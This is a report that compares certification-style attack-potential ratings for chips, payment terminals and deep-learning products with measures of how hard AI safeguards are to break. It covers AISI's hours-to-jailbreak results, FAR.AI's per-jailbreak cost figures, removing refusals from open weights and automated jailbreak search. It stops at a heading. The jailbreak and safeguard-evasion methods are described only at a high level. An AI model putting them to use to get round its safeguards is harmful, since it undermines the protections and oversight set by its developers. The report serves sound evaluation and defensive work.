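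Running a large model privately is more expensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for a leading Chinese open-weight model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model's weights. At one byte each, they take up about 2,800 gigabytes, so loading the whole model takes at least 28 graphics cards with 100 gigabytes of memory each. Each card may be standard equipment, but the complete machine could cost enough to count as specialised or bespoke.

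The attacker could rent the machine instead. Under the security-box rules, laboratories may have to treat bespoke equipment as specialised if attackers can rent it. The smartcard rules also let laboratories reconsider the bespoke label in that case. ENISA's examples of specialised equipment include hundreds of PCs linked across the internet. A rented group of graphics cards looks similar, although ENISA does not make that comparison.

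### How attackers get capable models

Whether the developer lets someone use a model often matters more than the model's price. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that a developer that hosts a model can restrict access, monitor use and update safeguards. The developer has much less control once copies of the weights have spread.

A developer can also keep a model to itself or offer it only to selected customers. Such a model resembles bespoke equipment, which under ENISA's definition can include items whose distribution is controlled. The resemblance would not last long if a comparable open-weight model soon appeared.

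Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how long that takes. For each open-weight release, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of general ability:

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
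| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The lag keeps growing until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by December 3, a month after its weights came out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average gap of about four months, based on Epoch AI's measure. Both estimates cover general ability, whereas AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months was for cybersecurity. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

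Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows how a developer can try to limit misuse of a model before publishing its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot released the model through its own apps and API on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from its training text and practice environments, but kept the model's general coding skills. AsiaOne quotes the company as saying it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

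Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts (not released) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the released model is Kimi K3 with much more training, so improving general coding skills probably improved hacking skills too.

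The advantage of filtering training data over safeguarding a hosted model is that every copy has the same gap in its training, and nobody has to monitor users to maintain it. But users can modify open weights, so the gap may not be permanent. Filtering also does little to limit attackers when DeepSeek's open model scores higher on the same test.

Comparisons with closed models can overstate how far behind such attackers are. On AISI's simulated network The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most cyber-capable US models reached 28.5, according to NIST, the American standards agency. But TechInformed points out that the testers had switched off the US closed models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. An attacker with an ordinary account might therefore get more help from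 a weaker model like Kimi K3 than from a stronger one that refuses the request.

### Samples and the risk of detection

The access factor covers access to the target of an attack, not to the attacker's tools. If someone uses a hosted model to attack a bank card and the model's developer bans their account, they lose a tool but still have the card. If they are attacking the model's safeguards, the ban cuts off their access to the target.

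In the smartcard method, access depends mainly on how many samples the attacker needs. AI might reduce this number by planning experiments better, but some AI techniques need a particular kind of sample. In a supervised learning attack, the attacker trains a program to recognise a chip's secrets from measurements of the chip. However capable the AI model is, this training requires a device whose secrets the attacker knows or can set. If no such device is available, ENISA considers the attack impractical. Evaluators who trained on an open sample must also consider whether an attacker could train on "sibling products" instead, which are related products in use that have fewer protections.

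The rules for security boxes also rate the window of opportunity, because a long period of access makes detection more likely. ENISA calls the window unlimited if there is no risk of detection, easy if the attack needs less than an hour of access, moderate if it needs less than a day, and difficult if it needs a week or more. If the attack takes longer than the opportunity lasts, the window is "none", and the attack is not exploitable. This happens, for example, when an attack on a key needs two weeks but the key changes every week.

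In that last case, AI could make a previously impossible attack possible by shortening it from two weeks to five days. AI could also help when the attacker can prepare elsewhere and needs only brief access to the device, since much of the preparation may be analysis or programming. It would help less if the attacker had to spend most of the time drilling through a casing.

If an AI service is itself the target, several of its limits resemble parts of the access factor. The comparisons in this table are likenesses and do not come from ENISA or another certification source:

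| Limit on an AI service | What it resembles | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Need for an account | Need for a sample | A service has no fixed production run |
| Account bans | Samples that an attack destroys | A developer may not notice the misuse |
| Query limits | A terminal that accepts 60 guesses an hour | Extra accounts may allow more queries |
| Monitoring | Risk of detection during the window of opportunity | The developer can use what it sees to protect every account |

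Accounts are a particularly loose match for samples, because ENISA's "not practical" limit depends partly on the size of the production run. How hard it is to get another account depends instead on the service's identity checks and on whether the developer can recognise a returning user. Both can change while the model stays the same.

None of these limits applies to a model whose weights the attacker has downloaded. Having the weights is closest to what the security-box rules call unlimited access.

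### Grades of inside knowledge

ENISA ties each grade of inside knowledge to particular protections:

| Grade | Who has the information | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, or any customer | None |
| Restricted | The developer and some other organisations | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Sensitive | Particular teams at the developer | Evaluated secure IT systems |
| Critical | Teams with a strict need to know | High-security IT and premises that detect and prevent attacks |
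| Critical+ | A few individuals | Very tight access control and individual undertakings |
| Not practical | Highly secured IT systems only | The protections for critical and critical+ information |

The developer organisation includes subcontractors involved in development and production, such as the company that makes the masks for printing a chip's circuits. Sharing information with an authorised laboratory or certification body does not lower its grade. If an attack needs several kinds of information, the highest grade counts.

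Critical+ information is protected partly by its size. The design of a modern chip fills huge databases that people can read only with special software. ENISA expects that extracting useful data from them would take so long that someone would probably notice, even if an insider helped. AI could weaken this argument by finding the useful parts faster, but the attacker would still need access to the databases and the software.

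The rules that protect these secrets also limit how defenders use AI. According to ICCC's *Evolving CC for the AI Era* (2026), a conference talk abstract, the security requirements for development sites effectively prohibit using cloud platforms and advanced AI tools for work on critical and critical+ information. The abstract describes how these requirements conflict with evaluators' urgent need for large cloud-based AI systems. An attacker who buys the chip and studies it without the secret documents faces no such restriction.

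### Reverse engineering with AI

Even if a developer keeps its documents secret, attackers can recover some information about a product's design by reverse engineering, which means examining the product to work out how it functions. The security-box rules take this into account. ENISA describes sensitive information as something an attacker may have to obtain by "social engineering" or "exhaustive reverse engineering". If a rating depends on critical information, the laboratory must also explain why the attacker could not have used time and expertise instead.

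A laboratory can already take AI into account under this instruction. If models make reverse engineering so easy that the attacker no longer needs the secret document, evaluators would rate the remaining work instead. The document's secrecy would then add less to the score, even though the developer protected it as well as before.

The AES example shows how this might work on the smartcard table. Critical design information contributes 6 of that attack's 26 points. In an invented variant, an attacker without that information reverse-engineers the chip instead. The identification phase then takes more than a month, and the attacker needs a bespoke workstation and a reverse-engineering expert as well as a power-analysis expert. These three changes add 2 points each, which offsets the 6 points lost and leaves the total at 26.

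If AI then replaced the second expert and brought the phase back under a month, the total would be 22, in the Enhanced-Basic range. However, the attack would still need bespoke equipment, and ENISA says this should lead to at least a Moderate rating. The laboratory would have to reconcile the total with that guidance, and the chip might keep its Moderate rating because of the expensive workstation.

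Software attacks often don't need such a machine. An attacker who has a copy of a program but not its source code can try to reconstruct how it works, and an AI agent could do much of that work. If this took little extra time or skill, the signature software in the Polish evaluation would lose most of its 11 points for source-code access. O'Donoghue asks whether, for software, a rating that included the work of reverse engineering would still need to count inside knowledge, though he adds that Common Criteria doesn't quite work this way.

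The hacking tests do not show how much AI shortens reverse engineering. Moonshot's test, for example, measures how many software flaws a model could exploit, not how long it would take to reconstruct a protected design. Recovering a chip's layout also takes hands-on lab work.

The threat to secrecy also depends on where the product runs. It is greatest for software that attackers can copy and examine on their own computers. If the program is protected inside a chip, they first have to extract it, and if it runs only on the developer's servers, they may see just its responses. Even a complete reconstruction of the design would not reveal a random key that a card generated for itself, so attackers would still have to extract the key from the card.

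## Adapting the table to software and AI products

Attacks differ from product to product, so certifiers have written separate tables for several kinds of hardware and are now trying to do the same for software and AI. An attacker who wants the keys from a bank card can buy several cards and ruin a few on a lab bench. Someone attacking a phone may be in another country and never touch the device, and someone attacking a face-recognition camera may only have to stand in front of it.

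### Why product groups have their own tables

The EUCC calls such a group a technical domain. Its products have "specific and similar security functionality" (regulation text as reproduced by Lexaris), so they face similar attacks and can share one table.

Devices with security boxes, such as payment terminals, form one domain. ENISA's table for them rates identification and exploitation separately, like the smartcard table, but it weighs the factors differently:

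| | Smartcards | Security boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, identification | 5 | 2 |
| Expert, exploitation | 4 | 3 |
| Highest grade of inside knowledge, identification | Critical+ (9) | Sensitive (3) |
| What matters about samples | How many | How many, and how complete they are |
| Window of opportunity | Not rated | Up to 4 in identification and 5 in exploitation |
| Total needed for High | 31 | 35 |

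The ratings for samples of a payment terminal show how closely a table can be tailored to a product. An attacker can still learn how the casing comes apart from a terminal without its final software, so that terminal scores 1 point. A working terminal with test keys scores 2 points, and one that can make real payments scores 4. If an attack needs several samples of one type, evaluators multiply the points by 1.5 for two devices and by 2 for three or four. An attack that needs one terminal without software and three with test keys would score 1 + (2 × 2) = 5. But the attacker could use four terminals with test keys instead, which would score 2 × 2 = 4, and evaluators use the lower score.

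Some devices in the domain also have their own annexes. One covers hardware security modules, which store and use keys for an organisation's servers. Another covers tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers drive. It includes an entry for the printer drawer, which smartcards don't have.

Because of this tailoring, totals from different tables are not comparable. A total of 32 is High for a smartcard but Moderate for a security box. ENISA has also postponed its advice on rating software attacks to later revisions of the security-box rules, which leaves a gap that matters for AI.

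### Where the smartcard table fits badly

GlobalPlatform rates software with the smartcard table, but O'Donoghue, the chair of its attack experts, doubts that the table fits. O'Donoghue argued in May 2026 that people use the method where its designers never intended, largely because few other methods are established. The method concentrates on physical attacks, which made sense for smartcards because their software is simple.

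Many modern phones have a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the main processor that runs sensitive software separately from the ordinary operating system. Because phones are connected to networks, remote attacks are generally of more interest than physical ones. The number of samples and the difficulty of removing a chip's packaging hardly matter in a remote attack.

The effect on the score can be large. An attack that needs one expert, an ordinary computer and no inside information would score 28 points in the smartcard table, even if finding it and repeating it each took more than four months. That total, made up of 16 points for time, 9 for expertise and 3 for equipment, is Moderate. A product whose easiest attack fits this description can't reach High unless the laboratory judges the attack "not practical".

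O'Donoghue also points out that smartcards often share keys, whereas each phone tends to have its own, so losing one key compromises a single phone. The loss becomes catastrophic if an attacker can easily recover keys from other phones too. The exploitation column doesn't fully capture this danger, because two attacks could take the same effort per phone when only one can run on a million phones at once.

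Attacks with several steps cause a further problem. O’Donoghue's example is an attack on a phone's trusted execution environment that combines four vulnerabilities. Each scores 6 to 8 points for identification, based on one expert, one phone, standard equipment and up to a week or a month of work. (ENISA's current table seems to give 8 or 9 points for that description.)

Adding the four scores would give 24 to 32 points, but ENISA's security-box rules forbid this because it would count the same expert and tools several times. Suppose a laboratory instead rated the four steps as one attack that took more than a month to develop. Identification would score 5 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment, or 11 in all. If the result were a program that a layman could run within an hour, exploitation would add only 2 points, for the computer. The total would then be 13, which is too low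 for any rating.

That score seems too low for a product that took four discoveries to defeat. O'Donoghue notes that successful remote attacks on these environments are rare outside the laboratory, that almost all of them combine several vulnerabilities, and that most vulnerabilities are unusable. But the rarity of attacks doesn't prove the score wrong. Attackers may have easier ways to get what they want from a phone, and a finished program that anyone can run is a serious danger however hard it was to write.

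GlobalPlatform's experts are working on a catalogue of attacks, a rating method suited to software and a procedure for cases where a laboratory can't demonstrate that a weakness is exploitable. O’Donoghue outlines three levels of resistance, without point values:

| Attacks the product resists | Attacker's expertise on the product | Time | Weaknesses involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Limited | Obvious ones |
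| Medium | Significant | Limited | Ones that require a good understanding of the code |
| Advanced | High | Significant | Ones that require a deep understanding of the code |

The outline separates general skill in analysing software, which an attacker needs, from experience with one developer's designs and countermeasures, which an attacker may also need. That experience is distinct from inside knowledge. The expertise levels are sensitive to AI, since the agents that O'Donoghue lists under time might also supply some of the expertise.

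GlobalPlatform has not settled whether the circumstances of an attack belong in the rating. Some attacks work only if the victim opens a file or the attacker already has certain privileges on the device. Needing privileges makes an attack harder, but relying on a careless victim mainly makes it less likely to succeed, so including the victim's behaviour would bring probability into a score that otherwise measures effort.

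The ICCC (2026) agenda lists a talk by a certifier from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security on a technical domain for software.

### A table for attacks on deep learning

Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, trains networks with many layers to recognise patterns in data. The planned standard ISO/IEC 25959, "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology", would give products that use deep learning their own table. It is primarily for image recognition, including face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance, but evaluators in other fields may also use it.

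Before testing a product, a laboratory has to search public sources for attacks that might work on it. The proposal that BSI put out for comment starts from the difficulty of doing this for AI products, given the volume of research. About 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in their titles, meaning attacks that mislead a model with a specially altered input. For "poisoning attacks", which tamper with the data a model learns from, the count is 613, and for "deep learning privacy" it is 568. Only 57 have "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw, in their titles.

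The comparison is rough, because people usually report ordinary software flaws in vulnerability databases rather than in research papers. Still, at ten minutes each, the 2,750 papers alone would take an evaluator about 458 hours, or more than eleven 40-hour weeks, while a low-assurance evaluation should take only a few months altogether.

The proposal uses attack potential as a filter. If a product only has to resist weak attackers, the laboratory can set aside papers whose attacks need a strong attacker. The laboratory is then using the table to choose which attacks to try, whereas a smartcard laboratory mostly uses it to rate attacks it has already carried out. A mistaken value in a smartcard rating produces a wrong score that the developer or certification body can question, but a mistake in the filter could mean that nobody tries the attack.

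To make the CEM's generic factors usable as a filter, the proposal would refine them with terms that researchers already use in their papers:

- **Access to the model's internals.** In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the model's workings. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data, the model's structure and the details of its defences.
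- **Computing time.** Some attacks need many hours on graphics processors.
- **Number of queries.** An attacker may have to submit many images to the model before finding one that misleads it.
- **Visibility.** A manipulation may be obvious to people or impossible for them to notice.

Visibility fits least naturally into a measure of effort, but it resembles the risk of detection in the CEM's window of opportunity. Its importance would vary with the product. Road staff may remove a conspicuous sticker from a stop sign, while there may be nobody to see a thief hold a picture up to a stolen phone.

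The CEM also has four levels of attack potential, while the EU's Cybersecurity Act has three levels of assurance: Basic, Substantial and High. The proposal matches attackers to the three levels through examples:

| Assurance level | Example | Attacks the laboratory concentrates on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Personal image recognition with no security role | Black-box attacks by people who know little about the product or about deep learning |
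| Substantial | A shop till that recognises items automatically | Physical attacks that researchers have shown to work in the real world, such as a patch that makes an expensive item register as a cheap one |
| High | Object recognition for autonomous driving | White-box attacks, including ones that defeat defences like the product's own |

At the Substantial level, the laboratory would spend little time on attacks that work only on digital image files. At the High level, it would try to make the most promising of those attacks work in front of a real camera, with changing light and viewing angles. The evaluators would then be developing attacks as well as reproducing published ones, which takes much more skill.

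The matching works best when the model's internals are secret. Many products contain models that anyone can download, and the existing tables would class full knowledge of such a model as public and give it no points. A fairly weak attacker might therefore be able to carry out a white-box attack on such a product, even though the proposal's example places white-box attacks at the High level. The attacker might still lack the training data or details of the defences, so evaluators would need to determine which internals an attack depends on.

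The Basic filter has a similar weakness. It excludes attacks in which the attacker trains a model to generate the misleading images, on the assumption that someone who knows little about deep learning could not do this. That assumption could be wrong if the attacker has free tools or an AI agent.

### How far the AI standards have got

Work on ISO/IEC 25959 began on September 18, 2025, according to *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. *ISO/IEC WD 25959*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS, shows that the text reached stage 20.60, the end of work on a working draft, on February 25, 2026. ISO also lists the project at that stage. A committee draft, a draft international standard and a final approval stage normally follow before publication.

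The draft continued to change after February. At its March meeting, the responsible working group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, asked experts for more attack scenarios by May 15. It set deadlines of June 12 for an updated draft and July 31 for comments on it. The group's next meeting was due in September or October (*Liaison Statement*, 2026).

The working group has not published the draft table or any point values, so readers cannot tell from public sources how many points a white-box attack or a thousand queries would earn. The group circulates its drafts to experts and can share them with partner organisations.

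Seira Hidano of KDDI Research, one of the project's editors, was scheduled to give an update on it at the October 1 session of the Common Criteria conference in Rome. The scenarios under development cover altered inputs, poisoned training data and model inversion, which means reconstructing training data from a model's answers. The talk was also due to cover language models and AI agents, which are very different from the stickers and shop tills in the proposal. A language model's input is text rather than a camera image, and an agent can take actions, so a successful attack may do more than produce a wrong label.

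Public ratings of attacks on AI exist outside certification. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper from two French industry groups, scores each attack from 1 to 3 on time, resources, expertise, knowledge of the system and access. It averages the five scores and rounds the result to measure "technical ease". A high score means an easy attack, the opposite of attack potential. For example, corrupting the data from which a public chatbot keeps learning scores 3 on every factor.

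Averaging can hide a serious obstacle. If an attack needs an administrator's rights but is otherwise as easy as possible, its values are 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The average of 2.6 rounds to 3, the same result as for an attack open to everyone. In certification, however, a single obstacle that makes an attack "not practical" decides the rating. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA describe their values as generic, subjective estimates that readers should adapt. They call the time scale "particularly fragile", since an attack that took a day three years ago may take less now.

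A table covers only one part of an evaluation, and the companion standard, ISO/IEC 26160, is about the rest. According to ISO's summary, it has notes on how to apply the existing assurance requirements, and the evaluators' individual tasks, to AI. It also considers a new class of security requirements for AI functions. ISO/IEC 26160 would help evaluators decide what an AI product must do and how to examine it, while ISO/IEC 25959 would help them judge how hard it is to attack. ISO/IEC 26160 is at an earlier stage. Its first working draft was due in June 2026, on the same day as the updated draft of the table.

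Both projects grew out of a study of AI evaluation that the working group began in April 2024. In a parallel study, the group is examining the target of evaluation, a concept built around IT products on the user's own premises. That study also covers cloud services and could lead to a new definition of the concept.

Even with both standards in place, somebody would have to write requirements for particular kinds of AI product. Technical communities in the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF) do much of this work for other products. CCUF's *Liaison Statement* (2026) lists nine communities, for products such as databases and printers, and none for AI. The forum named AI as a possible area for a new community. It also scheduled an hour on September 28 for the topic of evaluating AI (CCUF, 2026).

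### Repeatable tests and answers that vary

Common Criteria evaluations rely on a given input producing a predictable, repeatable output. Language models often answer the same question differently because they choose their words partly at random. According to ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), this makes the traditional methods for examining a product's design and testing its functions difficult or impossible to apply.

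The problem takes another form in image recognition. A trained network normally gives the same answer for the same image file, so a laboratory can repeat a digital test. It can't repeat a street scene exactly because the light, distance and camera angle change, so a sticker that misleads a car's camera at noon may fail at dusk.

Attack ratings account for chance better than functional tests do. Some attacks on chips succeed only occasionally, and evaluators allow for this by counting the extra time and samples needed. For a language model, they could similarly count the attempts an attacker needs. Showing that an attack does not work is harder.

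Suppose a manipulated input succeeds in 2% of independent attempts. An attacker would need 50 attempts on average, which could take less than an hour. A laboratory that tried the input 20 times would have a 67% chance of seeing no successes (0.98²⁰) and might wrongly conclude that the product resists the attack. The laboratory would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. It would need 2,995 attempts for the same chance if the input succeeded only once in a thousand attempts on average.

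Computers can run that many attempts, but the laboratory would have to repeat them for every variation of the attack. The laboratory could often make the model's answers repeatable by switching off the random choice of words, but then it would be testing a different configuration from the one customers use.

One reply is to make the overall result of the test repeatable, even though individual answers vary. Two laboratories would then compare success rates, with a margin of error. Statistical methods for this are under development, and ELOT's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* is a draft standard on using them to assess the robustness of neural networks. Certifiers also have some experience with products that vary. The users forum has a technical community for biometrics, where a fingerprint reader never gets exactly the same image of a finger twice.

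The talk on language models proposes two other solutions. In the long term, certifiers could add packages of requirements that define limits for a model's variable outputs. For now, a developer could isolate the model and treat it as a component with no security role. Predictable "mediator" components would enforce the security rules, and evaluators would examine the mediators instead of the model. The proposal is for EAL 2, the second-lowest of Common Criteria's seven standard assurance packages.

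In a company assistant that answers questions from internal documents, for example, isolation might mean that an ordinary program checks which documents an employee may read and passes only those to the model. The model could not reveal a document it had never received, however strangely it behaved. The laboratory could test the checking program in the usual way.

The resulting certificate would cover the checking program and almost nothing about the model. That is enough if the danger is that an employee sees the wrong document, but not if the answer itself is dangerous, such as harmful instructions or a stop sign read as a speed limit, because no simple, predictable rule can recognise every bad answer. The developer of a face-recognition lock could not declare the model irrelevant to security, because the model's decision is the security function.

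Another approach also avoids attacking the model directly. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a reusable set of requirements for systems that use machine learning. The laboratory would run traditional penetration tests on the AI-specific assets defined in a draft European standard. One advantage is that laboratories already know how to do such tests. But the approach could miss attackers who show the product a misleading image without breaking into anything, which is the kind of attack that prompted ISO/IEC 25959.

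Since 2025, the French agency ANSSI has been working with French evaluation laboratories and other organisations on methods for evaluating products that contain AI models. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes the results as generic approaches based on Common Criteria, with some extensions, for which the group wants international approval. These approaches are not tied to any particular use or evaluation level, so a laboratory that adopted them would still need a table, or something like it, to decide how strong an attacker each product must withstand.

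## Rating how hard a model's safeguards are to defeat

Someone with enough time and skill can probably defeat a frontier model's safeguards, just as they could the chip on a bank card. By late 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Resilient Cyber, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can block every hostile prompt.

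Testers therefore ask how much work a jailbreak takes. AISI reports the hours an expert needs, and FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, estimates the cost in dollars. Anthropic has drafted a scale that instead rates how serious a jailbreak is once someone has found it.

### Hours of expert work

AISI's red team, whose staff play the part of attackers, tests safeguards together with the companies that built them. The team records how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak that makes the model comply with a large share of the requests it should refuse. AISI calls such a jailbreak strong only if the model's answers are also nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

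AISI's best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and over 7 hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long. The first system only required finding and applying a weakness that was already public, while the second required developing a new attack.

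In spring 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious request they tried, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that OpenAI had supplied the requests and that the jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the fix, so the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier version.

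AISI also tested GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026 and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected that more testing would reveal similar ones.

These figures measure how long the work takes professionals. They leave out the years spent learning the skill and the time spent building tools for earlier tests. AISI expects a novice to take far longer. The experts presumably also avoid some of an attacker's problems, such as losing an account halfway through, because they work in partnership with developers.

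The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak is also a poor measure of how much harm it could do. A jailbreak that took seven hours to find may help an attacker less than one that took ten minutes, if the second works on a more capable model. AISI warns that a model's compliance does not show whether its answers are correct or whether a novice could use them. Uplift trials address that question.

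A single figure can't describe all of a developer's safeguards, or even all of one model's. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of AISI's red team said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others' took about five hours. Requests that a company has not worked hard to block can take only about ten minutes, even on a model where other requests take hours. Open-weight models are among the quickest to defeat, because attackers with the weights can switch off separate monitoring programs and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals.

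More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. Using data from a public attack competition, the AI Security Institute found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The effort a developer put into its defences seemed to matter much more.

All of these times are short by the standards of hardware certification. The smartcard table would give 0 points for an identification phase of 10 minutes and 1 point for one of seven hours, and the CEM table would give 0 for both. A 40-fold improvement is a real achievement for a developer, but it would add at most one point on these scales, which were designed for attacks that take months. Neither table is meant for rating safeguards, but the comparison shows how differently the two fields use the word "hard".

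### What the $58 figure measures

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that FAR.AI ran in June and July 2026 to compare several companies' safeguards under the same conditions. The tests used requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. FAR.AI collected 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them in 1,000 random ways. An experienced red-teamer then built another 500 combinations from techniques that tend to work.

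Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues screened the combinations in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in one subject, then on at least half of 24 others. Finally, they tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in that subject and counted any that succeeded on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

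| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

For the first two models, the average cost of a jailbreak is the total spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The figures for Grok 4.5 imply a total of about $3,650, or $3.65 per combination. About one combination in 16 worked, so each jailbreak cost roughly 16 times $3.65, or $58. Jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost more, mainly because they were rarer. Each combination cost about $5 to test, and one in 56 worked.

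The figure for the other two models is a statistical minimum. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, a researcher can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Timm and colleagues converted a limit of this kind into dollars, so their result depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the safeguards. If they had tried ten times as many combinations and none had worked, the minimum would have been about ten times higher.

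The technical report gives a second estimate, for an attacker who stops at the first success. This attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and tests the promising ones on about a hundred before relying on them. The calculation adjusts for jailbreaks that are nearly the same. The estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject. The report gives no such estimate for biology because no combination met the 75% bar there on either model.

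Timm and colleagues point out that both methods rank the models in the same order. The methods rank the subjects differently, however. On Grok 4.5, a cyber jailbreak costs $24 by the simple average, less than in any other subject. By the second method it costs $206, more than in chemistry, explosives or radiological and nuclear weapons. The dollar figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding which subject needs attention first.

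FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every subject, but the technical report requires success in only one, and Grok 4.5 resisted every combination in biology. Ten of the expert's combinations had worked in biology against its predecessor, Grok 4.3, so the developer seems to have strengthened the safeguards there while leaving those in other subjects about as weak as before or weaker.

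### What the dollar figures leave out

The figures cover only the fees for using the models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, calls these fees API credits. The figures exclude the attacker's own time and the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit, which Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has. FAR.AI's announcement therefore says the figures are "not a price anyone would pay on a market".

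They also describe an attacker with little skill, who combines techniques at random. When the expert chose the combinations, 77% worked on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6% and 2% of random combinations. An attacker with that expert's judgement would need one or two attempts on average instead of 16 or 56. The CEM describes this trade between expertise and time, but FAR.AI did not price the expert's work.

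Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which tend to be stronger and more expensive. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Their automatic grader missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified but counted only about 2% of the failures as successes, so they may have undercounted jailbreaks.

These omissions help explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found them for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. AISI's experts could study the safeguards and change their approach, whereas FAR.AI ran a fixed list. Even at $1,000 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $6,000, less than half of the $14,200 minimum that FAR.AI gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. That minimum applies only to FAR.AI's search method, and a more skilled attacker may find a cheaper one.

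The low figures are more informative than the high ones. If a random search finds a jailbreak for $58, the safeguards are weak, regardless of what a better attacker could do. FAR.AI argues that this matters beyond that one model, because someone refused by one model can try another. Similarly, a certified product's rating depends on its easiest successful attack, though the AI model with the weakest safeguards may also be less useful to the attacker.

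Developers often publish refusal rates. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusal rates do not show how long an attacker would need to find an attack that still works, or whether that attack would work on other requests.

### When software does the searching

FAR.AI's toolkit is a simple example of automation, and AISI's experts also use software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team using an algorithm to send thousands of questions to an AI system that had at first refused to help. It is unclear how much of the six hours on GPT-5.5 involved such tools.

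In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers also automate the search. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A thousand GPUs would need about a month to do this. The company has also trained a model, GPT-Red, to discover new attack strategies, and it improves with more computing power.

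Automation makes expert hours harder to interpret, because if a tool does half of an expert's work, the hours can halve while the safeguards stay the same. AISI needed over seven hours for a system released by 2025 and six hours for GPT-5.5 in 2026. This doesn't establish that safeguards had stopped improving, since the requests concerned biology in one case and hacking in the other, and the experts may have had better software the second time.

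An attacker who relies on software needs less human effort but sends more queries, which cost money and may attract attention. A developer is much more likely to notice thousands of failed requests from one account than a few careful ones. A rating therefore needs to include query fees and the risk of detection as well as expert hours. It also needs to include the skill required to build the software, though attackers may no longer need that skill once somebody shares the software.

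### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

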